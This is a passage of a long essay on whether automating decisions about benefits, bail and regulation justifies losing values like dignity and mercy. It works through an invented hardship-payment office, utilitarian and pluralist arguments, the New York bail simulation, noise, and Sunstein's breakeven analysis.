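# Whether efficiency gains justify sacrificing hard-to-quantify human values in automated decision-making

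## What is traded when a decision is automated

Governments, banks, employers and insurers decide who gets a benefit, a loan or an interview, and on what terms. Many now leave some or all of this work to software. Automation usually brings measurable gains, such as lower costs and shorter queues. It may also remove things that people value but nobody has a good way to measure, such as mercy, dignity, the chance to be heard and a person who answers for the outcome. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about whether the gains can justify those losses.

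Automated decision-making means that a computer system makes a decision about a person or effectively settles it before a human signs it off. British law uses the term more narrowly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator, says in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), that the legal provisions apply only where no human has any meaningful involvement and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. That definition is too narrow here because signing off takes little effort, and a clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations a day is not really making the decisions. When the ICO examined recruitment software used by more than thirty employers, it found that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *ICO publishes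 guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes three ways to give software a decision rule. Programmers may translate an institution's written rules into code. They may train a model to imitate past human decisions, such as the marks teachers gave to essays. Or they may pick a measurable outcome and use data to find which facts about a person predict it. A college could, for instance, admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. Grades would then be the target, or objective function, which is the quantity a system is built to maximize or minimize. They would also be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the college really cares about, which presumably includes more than grades.

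### An invented hardship office

Suppose a hypothetical office decides 100,000 claims for hardship payments a year (all figures here are invented). Caseworkers now make the decisions, claimants wait twelve weeks, and 15% of the decisions are wrong. An automated system would take a day, get 10% wrong and save $40 million a year. Claimants would lose the hearing, leniency in unusual cases and a named person who answers for the decision. About 4,000 claims a year depend on unusual circumstances. For example, a woman may have savings on paper, but in an account that her violent husband controls.

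Wrong decisions fall from 15,000 to 10,000 a year, a net reduction of 5,000. The system might correct 8,000 of the caseworkers' mistakes and make 3,000 new ones, and the new mistakes would affect people whom the caseworkers had treated correctly. It is also unclear how many of the 4,000 unusual claims are counted among the 10,000 errors, because that depends on who is checking. An auditor who strictly applies the written rules would count a refusal as correct even if a sensible caseworker would have reversed it.

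### Four gains that the office can count

An efficiency gain means getting more of a measured result from the same resources, or the same result from fewer. The hardship office could hope for four such gains, which don't all go to the same people.

There is a serious case that software can raise accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct by some agreed standard. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI help with initial processing can improve accuracy where error rates are already substantial and inconsistency is widespread, as in many agencies with heavy caseloads. It adds that a court-ordered repair to an algorithm affects every case the system handles, whereas a ruling against one caseworker may not change how others decide. However, a fault in the algorithm also affects every case.

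Cost here means the money saved, which is $400 a claim. The saving goes to the office or to taxpayers, and helps claimants only if somebody decides to spend it on them. Spending all of it on the 4,000 unusual claims would provide $10,000 for each.

Claimants do benefit from faster decisions. For a family behind on the rent, a correct payment tomorrow may be worth much more than the same payment in twelve weeks. But the office could also shorten the queue by hiring more caseworkers, which would cost money instead of saving it.

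Consistency means that similar cases get similar answers. Its opposite is noise, the unwanted variation between judgments of cases that deserve the same answer. For example, one claimant gets a generous caseworker and her neighbour gets a strict one. This is unfair to the neighbour and makes planning difficult, because nobody can predict what the office will do. But consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers, a useless rule that he can apply with perfect consistency.

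All four gains could appear in the office's annual accounts, but they may not be enough to make its decisions acceptable to the people subject to them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient for a public agency, and lists reason-giving, participation and review as primary requirements alongside accuracy and efficiency.

### Five ways a value can resist numbers

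A hard-to-quantify value is something people have reason to care about but for which no agreed and adequate number exists. In *The Limits of Quantification*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) distinguishes three reasons the number can be missing: we lack the knowledge, there is no suitable price, or the goods are too different to convert into one another. Automation calls for adding two more reasons, which are that some values lie in the process itself and some change when they are measured. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

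Often the facts are unknown. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated assessment for state-funded home care in which a form included a question about foot problems. The assessor recorded that there were none, because the person was an amputee. An agency can't count such entries from its files, since the form has no place for the missing fact. It makes sense to find out, and the hardship office could do so by holding hearings for a random thousand claimants after the system had decided and counting how many decisions the hearings reversed.

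In other cases the facts are known, but there is no accepted way to price what is at stake. Suppose researchers learn that people in wheelchairs would pay at most $200 a year for independent access to public bathrooms. Economists commonly use this maximum, called willingness to pay, as a measure of value. Sunstein doubts that it settles what access is worth. Access might improve the lives of those who gain it by far more than the figure suggests, and equal opportunity for disabled people may be a goal in its own right. More surveys wouldn't resolve that doubt. People would have to argue about which measure is right, perhaps treating the $200 as a lower bound.

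Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The standard example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is the philosopher Joseph Raz's case of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. If some choices really are like this, neither better data nor a better price will settle them, because there is no single best answer. Somebody still has to choose, so the question becomes who should. A caseworker may face such a choice when deciding between leniency towards a claimant who missed the deadline and fairness to those who met it.

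A process value lies in how, or by whom, a decision is made rather than in its result. In *Evaluating and Improving Legal Processes*, the American legal theorist Robert Summers (1974) argued for judging legal procedures on such values as well as on their results. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts medical diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A cancer patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may hardly care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But a robot judge seems to Tasioulas to sacrifice the reciprocity between fellow citizens on which the rule of law depends, even if its sentences are less biased than a human's. If he is right, measuring outcomes can't reveal this loss and improving them can't repair it. The institution must either keep the relevant part of the procedure or admit that it is giving that part up.

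Measuring an activity can change it. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) had 105 students colour in shapes for ten minutes. Students who saw a running count coloured more shapes (an average of 8.68, against 6.91), but their drawings were less creative and they reported less enjoyment (4.63 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). The difference in enjoyment just missed statistical significance (p = .062), though Etkin's further experiments with walking and reading support the same conclusion. A price can have a similar effect. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began fining them for it, and that lateness did not fall when the fines stopped.

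Measuring more could make matters worse here. If the hardship office scored its caseworkers' compassion by the number of exceptions they granted, they would soon grant more, but it would be hard to say whether they had become more compassionate. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues that people can use a metric as a proxy as long as they regularly step back, ask whether it still serves the richer value behind it, and drop it if it doesn't. The danger comes when they deliberate in terms of the metric instead of that value.

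### An unmeasured value may still be safe

A decision-maker can leave a value out of a calculation without giving it up. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. According to Sunstein, it expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring only $265 million to $396 million in quantifiable benefits. It went ahead partly because some of the deaths the rule could prevent were those of small children run over by their own parents, and the standard dollar figure for a life seemed to miss the parents' anguish, which the department never measured.

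An institution can also measure a value and still sacrifice it. The hardship office might commission an excellent study of what hearings are worth to claimants, publish the number and abolish the hearings anyway.

The easiest mistake is to treat a value that nobody has measured as if it were worth zero. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden 2019) quotes a warning from the White House budget office that a calculation of net benefits can mislead when analysts cannot put important benefits and costs into money. But an automated system does not necessarily destroy the values it leaves uncounted. The hardship office has no measure of dignity, yet a claimant who gets her money in a day, without begging a landlord for three months' grace, may well keep more of her dignity than she would under the caseworkers.

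### Utilitarians, welfarists and pluralists

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. It is reputed to favour automation, and it may do so in the hardship office, where automation means 5,000 fewer errors and $40 million to spend. But a utilitarian has to count everything that affects well-being, including the distress of people whom no one will listen to. If wrongly refusing the woman with the violent husband does as much harm as a dozen ordinary mistakes, the total could easily count against the system. Utilitarians also needn't want officials to decide by calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes a criterion of right action from a procedure for making decisions, and utilitarians could favour giving human caseworkers wide discretion (permission to depart from a rule or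 recommendation in a particular case) if they thought this procedure did the most good.

Welfarism is the broader view that a policy should be judged only by its effects on well-being, however one adds them up. Utilitarians are welfarists who judge by total well-being. Other welfarists give extra weight to the worst off, which matters in an office whose claimants are by definition in hardship. For any welfarist, losing the hearing matters only if the hearing made claimants feel better, led to better decisions for them, or benefited someone else. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, reports a remark by the philosopher Simon Keller that supports this reasoning: it should give us pause when a view requires us to make some people worse off to uphold a value that benefits no one.

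Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, not reducible to one. Justice, mercy and knowledge would each matter in their own right, not merely as ways to happiness. A pluralist can still think that some people's values are plainly mistaken, so pluralism is not relativism. Pluralists disagree about whether basic values are ever incommensurable. They can also support automation. Equal treatment is a value, and so is not keeping poor people waiting, so a pluralist might want the system installed at once to shorten the twelve-week queue and stop decisions from depending on which caseworker handles the case.

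These theories divide into four positions on automating decisions at the hardship office and elsewhere, rather than simply for and against. Some hold that the office should switch the system on if people are better off on the whole, and that the lost hearing counts only through its effects on them. Others would first put a value on what is lost, or at least a bound on that value, so that the office has to compare it openly with the errors prevented and the money saved. A third group holds that mercy and speed have no common unit, so the office must choose between them by judgment and defend its choice. A fourth holds that it matters in itself who decides, so a claimant whom no human being has heard has lost something even when the machine gets her case right.

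## The utilitarian case for taking the efficiency gain

A utilitarian argument for switching on the hardship office's system needs four premises:

1. What matters is the well-being of everyone the decision affects.
2. For the same money, the system leaves claimants better off than the caseworkers do.
3. The money it saves will do good somewhere else.
4. Losing the hearing, the leniency and the named official costs less well-being than the change brings.

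If all four are true, keeping the caseworkers makes people worse off on the whole, and anyone who wants to keep them has to explain why that is acceptable.

The utilitarian argument's strongest point is that the caseworkers' errors, delays and inconsistencies are also losses of human value. Caseworkers get 15,000 claims a year wrong, and some of the people they wrongly refuse will lose their homes. A hundred thousand claimants waiting twelve weeks each spend 1.2 million weeks waiting, or about 23,000 years. Claimants who happen to get a strict caseworker are also treated unjustly, even though nobody means any harm. People may overlook these losses because they are used to them.

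### From Bentham to Hare

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), judged both private actions and government measures by their tendency to increase or reduce happiness. He applied the same test to courts and thought legal procedure should aim at correct decisions while avoiding delay, expense and "vexation", which is close to the hardship office's own list of gains. John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) gave more weight to what the office can't count. Mill thought that some pleasures were better in kind than others, and that a sense of dignity was an essential part of happiness for people who felt it strongly. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), insisted that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, so a claimant meeting an official in person counts for no more than one whose file is still waiting.

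Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the usual utilitarian standard as a sum, V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, where each w is one person's well-being. They distinguish choosing the single act with the best consequences from choosing the set of rules with the best consequences. An automated system is a set of rules, which the office chooses once and applies to 100,000 claims. A utilitarian should therefore compare a whole year of the system's decisions with a whole year of the caseworkers', rather than judge either by a single good or bad decision.

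Utilitarians can also support rules that officials may not bend. R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distinguished two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles without calculating, because they are short of time and information and tend to cheat in their own favour. At the critical level, they work out which principles would do the most good if people held to them firmly. A follower of Hare could install the system, require the office to let every claimant talk to someone before a refusal, and forbid managers to waive the requirement in a busy month. But if hearings turned out to do no good, a follower of Hare would drop them, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks the office owes claimants a hearing regardless.

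### Formulas against experts

Evidence that a formula can outperform an experienced professional predates modern computing. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared the two on questions such as whether a prisoner would violate parole. The formula did about as well as the professional or better in all but one. By the time Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, there were nearly a hundred comparisons, and the formula had matched or beaten the professionals in virtually all of them. In one, 29 judges used the results of a personality test to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The judges were right 62% of the time on average and the best of them 67%, while a simple formula was right 70% of the time.

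The formulas were simple. Their main advantage was that they gave the same fact the same weight every time, which people find hard to do. Meehl also saw where they would fail. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The claimant whose violent husband controls her savings is a similar case, because a system that uses only her bank balance will assess her claim wrongly.

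These studies concerned predictions that researchers could later check, such as parole violations, which leave a record. No comparable record shows whether a claimant who missed a deadline deserved leniency, so Meehl's results support automating some of the office's judgments much more strongly than others.

### The bail simulation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. By law the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to make that prediction, then simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. Given one released defendant who offended and one who didn't, the algorithm assigned the higher risk to the one who offended only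 about 71% of the time.

Testing the algorithm against the judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might have jailed someone for a good reason that was missing from the file, such as threatening behaviour in court, and the algorithm might then wrongly classify him as safe to release. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by relying on differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random.

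In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm then selects for jail the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. That leaves 80 free, as many as the strict judge released, and there are records of how all 80 behaved because the lenient judge actually released them. If they offended less than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The method assumes that both judges are equally good at spotting warning signs outside the file.

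The design also avoids an argument about how to weigh crime against jailing. Let *a* be the harm done when a released defendant offends and *b* the harm of jailing someone. A judge trying to minimize harm would release anyone whose risk of offending is below *b/a*. People disagree about both quantities. But if two methods jail the same number of people, the one that leads to less crime is better whatever *a* and *b* are, provided that crime and jailing are the only things that matter.

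Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from simulations that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jail 42.0% fewer people without increasing crime. (The version published in 2018 has 24.7% and 41.9%.) One reason, according to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), is that judges put too much weight on the current charge and too little on the defendant's prior record. It adds that African-American and Hispanic defendants would gain the most from a smaller jail population, since they account for nearly 90% of jail spells.

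However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, points out that "crime" in this simulation mostly means failing to turn up in court. That measure suits New York, where judges could legally consider only whether a defendant would return to court, according to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural research group that helped build a later assessment tool for the city. But preventing a missed court date does much less for well-being than preventing an assault.

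Judges may also care about things other than crime and jailing. At an event at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested that a judge might consider whether a defendant who had informed on his gang would be safe on the streets, or how being trusted by someone in authority might improve his life. If a judge jails a low-risk defendant to protect him, the simulation counts it as a mistake.

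Kleinberg and colleagues checked for several aims that judges might have had. The algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, which judges may have cared about especially. It could also deliver its gains while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail, in case judges were trying to avoid racial disparities. *Man and machine* reports that the gains also held after allowing for defendants' employment and marital status, in case judges were sparing people with jobs or spouses to lose.

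That is a good answer for aims that can be measured in the data, but it can't cover Chang's examples. In a follow-up on New York judges, the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) acknowledged that researchers do not know the judges' preferences, which might include leniency towards young defendants or those with unusual family circumstances. *Man and machine* also describes a re-analysis of the same data in which the effect of replacing every judge's decisions depended on assumptions about what policymakers wanted. So the simulation is strong evidence that judges predict badly, but weaker evidence that replacing them would leave people better off.

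One algorithm's good performance also doesn't show that the products courts buy work well. *Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### Noise and the moral case for reducing it

The bail researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions rather than who would offend. According to *Man and machine*, this model did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It had learned their general policy without their inconsistency, so the inconsistency was probably harmful.

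Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such inconsistency noise in their 2021 book *Noise*. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book, describes its types. Level noise comes from some judges being more severe overall than others. Pattern noise comes from judges reacting differently to particular kinds of case, as when one is hard on car thieves and easy on fraudsters while a colleague is the reverse. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, the variation within one person from day to day, perhaps because of mood or the weather.

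An organization can measure noise by giving the same cases to several people, even if it doesn't know the right answers. In an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, Kahneman described one such audit at an insurance company. Executives typically expected two underwriters' premiums for the same case to differ by about 10%, but nobody at the company had known that the difference was closer to 50%.

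Noise matters even when decisions are right on average. A standard formula in statistics shows why:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average (their standard deviation). If the caseworkers' awards are $100 too low on average, with a spread of $200, the mean squared error is 10,000 + 40,000 = 50,000. Eliminating noise would remove 80% of it without changing the average award. But the formula treats an award $200 too low as no worse than one $200 too high, which is hard to accept when a family is behind on its rent.

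Sunstein made the moral case at the event held by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He argued that noise is not only unfair but also harmful, because mistakes in opposite directions usually add up instead of cancelling out. At the hardship office, overpaying one claimant does not help another whom a caseworker has wrongly refused.

Everyone opposes noise if it means *unwanted* variation, but people disagree about which variation is unwanted. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* asks why the lenient judges, rather than the average ones, should count as noisy, and Tasioulas replies that some apparent noise is legitimate variation. Kahneman told Frueh that a decision-maker should be free to act on a "deal-breaker", a single fact important enough to settle the case, but that people give too much weight to lesser details. A utilitarian can agree with all of this and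 try to remove only the variation that does no good. An audit will show the office how much its caseworkers disagree, but not which of them is right.

Automation also removes noise less reliably than its supporters suggest. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same file, but *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects to treating machine learning as equally noiseless. A language model can give two different answers if a clerk submits the same claim twice.

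### Whether the savings arrive

The hardship office expects to save $40 million a year. Finland's finance ministry expects AI to raise public-sector productivity by at least 20%, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026). Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, told reporters that studies had typically found gains of only a few per cent. Most of them covered private companies, but he saw no reason for the public sector to differ much. In *Finland* (2026), the IMF is more hopeful that AI could free up public resources, though it warns that agencies tend to adopt the technology separately and inefficiently.

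*AI, automation, and public authority* (FEPS, November 2026), a study of Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish agencies based on interviews and documents, supports doubts about the efficiency gain. It concludes that automation may speed up routine processing but also creates new kinds of work. *Raportti* (Finér, 2026), a Finnish summary of the study, reports that the technology had not brought the public sector quick savings. Finland's immigration service, for instance, now automates decisions on eight types of residence permit, and its staff spend more of their time on complicated cases, quality control and testing the software.

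Nav, Norway's welfare agency, has automated decisions on sickness benefit since 2018. Finér writes that one employee could previously handle more than a hundred cases a day. After Nav automated the easy cases, the number fell below ten, because the remaining cases take much longer. The easy cases had made up most of the caseload but a much smaller share of the work.

The same thing could happen at the hardship office if it automated only its easy claims. Suppose that of every 100 claims, 90 take five minutes each and 10 take fifty. The easy claims need 450 minutes in total and the hard ones 500, so automating 90% of the claims would save only 47% of the caseworkers' time. That figure leaves out the cost of the software and the time spent checking its decisions.

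This evidence has limits. The study examined three agencies in detail. It belongs to a programme that FEPS, a European social-democratic foundation, runs with Nordic think tanks and trade unions, which have an interest in public-sector jobs. The three agencies began automating between 2016 and 2020, so their experience is a poor guide to what newer AI could save. Savings may also take longer to appear.

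If the office saved only a tenth of the expected amount and spent it all on the 4,000 unusual claims, each claim would get $1,000 instead of $10,000. This would weaken the utilitarian case but not necessarily defeat it, since a system that saved no money might still be worth having if it prevented 5,000 errors and ended the twelve-week wait.

### How much the unmeasured loss weighs

Kahneman told Frueh that, other things being equal, people would rather have a human than an algorithm diagnose or sentence them, and he called this an emotional preference. The distress behind it still counts for a utilitarian, and there is evidence that it is real. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation in eight European countries, found that some people welcome automation but many of those affected, including the most disadvantaged, find it burdensome and lose trust in welfare institutions.

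Nobody has measured how much well-being such people lose. In the scenario where the system corrects 8,000 mistakes and makes 3,000 new ones, the new mistakes outweigh the corrections only if they do, on average, more than about 2.7 times as much harm as the mistakes corrected. That is quite possible if they fall mainly on people like the woman with the violent husband. The hardship office would then need the faster payments and the savings to make up the difference.

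The office may not have to choose between the system and the caseworkers. Card and Smith observe that treating a decision as a simple yes or no can hide better options, and a utilitarian should look for the best one. The office could let the system approve claims within a day and send every proposed refusal to a person. If there were 30,000 proposed refusals and each hearing cost $400, the hearings would cost $12 million, leaving $28 million of the promised saving. Utilitarianism may therefore support automation but not the particular system the office has in mind.

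### Who bears the loss

A net reduction of 5,000 errors does not help the 3,000 people whom the caseworkers would have treated correctly. John Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist for her own later benefit, but it is different when one person suffers and somebody else benefits. Card and Smith make the related point that, under a sum, two situations with the same total count as equally good, however unequally people fare in them.

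Economists have a partial reply, which is to weight gains and losses by the income of the person affected. A common formula multiplies each dollar by (average income ÷ the person's income)^η, where η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 1, a dollar for a claimant living on $10,000 a year counts five times as much as a dollar for a taxpayer living on $50,000. Returning the office's $40 million to such taxpayers would then do as much good as giving $8 million to such claimants. This is still utilitarianism, since the weights estimate how much each dollar adds to a person's well-being.

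Income weights don't help much in comparing claimants, because all the claimants are poor. To compare them, the office would have to go beyond utilitarianism, as some welfarists do by giving extra weight to the worst off. Card and Smith warn that most such fixes seem to undermine the simplicity that made utilitarianism attractive, and that choosing how to value outcomes is a political act.

The caseworkers' mistakes may also fall unfairly. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of release decisions, not from differences in risk. Keeping human judges also means accepting how losses are distributed under their decisions, and in the bail simulation the algorithm reduced the burden on the groups who bore most of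 it.

Weighting doesn't fully answer Rawls's objection. Enough small gains to other people will outweigh one claimant's loss, however heavily the office weights it, and she may reasonably feel that those gains don't justify her loss. But if the office keeps its caseworkers, it will also have to justify that choice to the 8,000 people whose claims the system would have decided correctly.

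## The case for putting a value, or a bound, on everything

Nobody has measured how much claimants would lose without the hearing, the leniency and the named official, but many welfarists think the hardship office can't avoid judging the size of that loss. When the office chooses between installing the system and keeping the caseworkers, it implicitly decides whether the gain is worth more than what claimants would lose. Officials who refuse to put a number on a hearing still have to decide how much to spend on hearings, even if they spend nothing.

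American regulators constantly have to weigh values that are hard to quantify. Since 1981, presidents have required most federal agencies to set out the costs and benefits of major regulations and, where the law allows, to show that the benefits justify the costs. In 2011 President Obama also allowed agencies to consider values such as human dignity and fairness, and to discuss in words any they couldn't quantify. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein proposed a more disciplined way to handle such values. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews regulations, so he is partly assessing rules he helped shape.

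### Breakeven analysis

In breakeven analysis, an official asks how much an unmeasured benefit would have to be worth to change the decision, rather than what it is worth. Businesses do this too. Sunstein imagines a property company that doesn't know what its apartments will rent for, but knows that worse ones nearby rent for $900 a month. If the company needs only $800 a month from each to justify the investment, it can go ahead without a better estimate.

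How much the method helps depends on why the number is missing. Sunstein gives three possible reasons: we lack the knowledge, there is no suitable price, or the goods are too different to convert. He designed the method mainly for the first. An agency may know how many people a rule will help but not what the help is worth in money, or the reverse, and a rough limit on the missing quantity may be enough. Where there is no suitable price, he thinks willingness to pay might still serve as a lower limit. He also argues that officials have to make trade-offs even between goods that seem too different to convert.

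Sunstein would have officials first look for a bound on the benefits they can't measure. A rule that costs $200 million is worth having if those benefits are worth at least that much. If they couldn't be worth that much, the agency should drop the rule.

Officials who have no bound can look for a comparable harm or benefit that an agency has already valued. The best-known example is the value of a statistical life. If people would pay $90 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, 100,000 people would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Sunstein suggests using that figure as a ceiling for nonfatal harms. The Environmental Protection Agency also had values for a non-fatal heart attack ($100,000 to $200,000) and an emergency visit for asthma ($430).

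If comparisons don't help either, officials can state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost, which Sunstein calls conditional justification. For instance, the Department of Homeland Security calculated that controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be made into bombs, would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack like the Oklahoma City bombing every 14.1 years. Nobody knew whether the controls would prevent that many, but critics knew which assumption to challenge.

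### Three American regulations

In 2002 a father backing his SUV into the driveway killed his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen. Five years later Congress passed a law named after him, which required the U.S. Department of Transportation to improve drivers' view of what is behind them. Such accidents killed about 210 people a year, according to research for the department. Children under five accounted for 31% of the deaths and people 70 or older for 26%.

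The department's main estimates put the cost of requiring cameras at $546 million to $620 million and the measurable benefits at $265 million to $396 million, leaving a gap of $150 million to $355 million. Its highest estimate of the benefits, $595 million, would have covered the cost unless the cost fell in the top third of its range. The department went ahead partly because of benefits it hadn't priced, including easier parking and preventing the parents' anguish.

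Sunstein thinks it could have made a better argument. He puts the shortfall at around $200 million. He supposes that easier driving is worth at least $30 a car, which by his estimate would add $180 million in benefits. He also cites evidence that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure, which would add another $45 million. Together, these benefits would cover the shortfall.

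But at $30 per car, it would take six million cars to reach $180 million. The department expected up to 73% of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without the rule. If Americans buy 17 million vehicles a year, the rule might add cameras to as few as 4.6 million of them, worth $138 million. The benefits would then fall slightly short again, before counting the particular horror of killing one's own child.

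The $30 figure looks conservative. Sunstein (2019), in *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, reports a survey that asked people how much they would have to be paid to choose a car without a camera. About 56% wanted $300 or more, and fewer than 6% would accept $50 or less, almost none of whom owned a car with a camera. People often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it, so the survey may exaggerate what cameras are worth. Still, it supports Sunstein's suggestion that people may not know the value of something until they have experienced it. The same could be true of a hearing or a payment that arrives in a day.

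Dignity was central to a 2010 rule on wheelchair access to toilets. The Department of Justice estimated that better access would save five and a half minutes a visit. It could price that time but not the humiliation of having to ask someone for help, so it calculated breakeven values. For toilet rooms with doors that swing outwards, the costs exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million a year. Wheelchair users would make about 677 million visits a year to these rooms, so the rule would break even if they valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. Rooms with doors that swing inwards cost more to alter and would serve far fewer people, and their breakeven value was about $2.20 a visit.

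Neither number is an estimate of what dignity is worth, because one breakeven value is about 45 times the other, while the humiliation is presumably the same whichever way the door opens. Sunstein also warns that small units can make a large cost look trivial. Someone who uses a toilet at work twice a day, 300 days a year, makes 600 visits, which at $2 each comes to $1,200 a year. That may well be worth paying, but less obviously so than 5 cents.

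In a 2012 rule on sexual abuse in prisons, the same department tried to price the harm itself. *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Posner and Sunstein, 2017) describes how the department used a survey of what the public would pay to prevent a rape to arrive at about $310,000 per adult victim. Estimates based on legal compensation were $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile. The rule would cost about $470 million a year, and the department concluded that the rule would break even by preventing 1,671 of the 209,400 annual cases, or less than 1%.

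Survey respondents were thinking of victims outside prison and might have offered less to protect prisoners. The department refused to lower the figure to account for this. Here it respected prisoners' dignity by deciding which preferences to ignore, a decision that more surveys could not have settled.

Sunstein thinks the department should also have explained why it expected to prevent at least 1,671 cases. Farber (2014) warns in *Breaking Bad?* that once a breakeven test shows a proposal is better than doing nothing, officials may stop looking for a better one. Several commentators urged the department to make the standards stricter because they passed the test so easily, but it declined.

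### Paying for moral commitments

The prison survey asked people what they would pay to protect somebody else. Posner and Sunstein want agencies to consider such concerns more generally. Suppose Sam cares about dolphins and suffers when he hears that fishing nets are killing them. A welfarist has no reason to ignore his suffering, and Posner and Sunstein think the best measure of it is what he would pay to prevent the killing.

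Posner and Sunstein do not think this captures what the dolphins' lives are worth. If everyone stopped caring about dolphins, Sam's part of the benefit would disappear, but the nets would harm the dolphins just as much. Posner and Sunstein would also exclude money that people would pay purely on principle, without feeling any loss themselves, because the aim is to measure well-being. And regulators could ignore commitments that conflict with the law, such as a belief in racial segregation.

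Finding out what people would really pay is difficult. A survey might find that the average American would give $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic. Similar surveys might find the same for a thousand other causes, but few households would spend $5,000 a year on them all. Posner and Sunstein acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have solved it. They note that in some cases an agency may only be able to say that the value is more than zero.

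### The hardship office's breakeven point

If each wrong decision at the hardship office does $2,000 worth of harm, preventing 5,000 of them is worth $10 million. Together with the $40 million saved, the gain is $50 million a year, or $500 a claimant. If the loss falls only on the 4,000 unusual claims, it must average more than $12,500 a claim to outweigh the gain.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions:

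| Assumption | Yearly gain | Loss per affected claim that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $50 million | $12,500 |
| Only a tenth of the $40 million arrives | $14 million | $3,500 |
| Each wrong decision does $6,000 worth of harm | $70 million | $17,500 |
| Only 1,000 of the 4,000 unusual claimants lose anything | $50 million | $50,000 |

The table shows what would be most useful for the office to find out. Trial hearings would reveal roughly how many unusual claims the system gets wrong, but a thousand randomly chosen claims would include only about 40 unusual ones, so the office might need several thousand hearings. It could afford them at $400 each.

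It is harder to say whether $12,500 is a lot. Most people would put the harm far higher if a refusal forces the woman with the violent husband to live with him for another year. But $12,500 looks much too high for a man who missed a deadline and has to wait a month to reapply. The office needs the average over all 4,000, and would have to guess how many are more like the woman than the man.

Other people's moral commitments could also change the answer. If the country has 50 million adults and they would pay an average of $1 a year to know that nobody in desperate need goes unheard, their concern alone would cancel the $50 million gain. If they would pay an average of only 20 cents, their concern would cancel only a fifth of the gain. It would be worrying if the decision depended on which of these answers people gave to a question they had never considered.

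Rawls objected to adding up different people's gains and losses, and his objection would still apply if the figures were perfect. Someone who shares it can accept every calculation and still oppose the system.

### Poor people's willingness to pay

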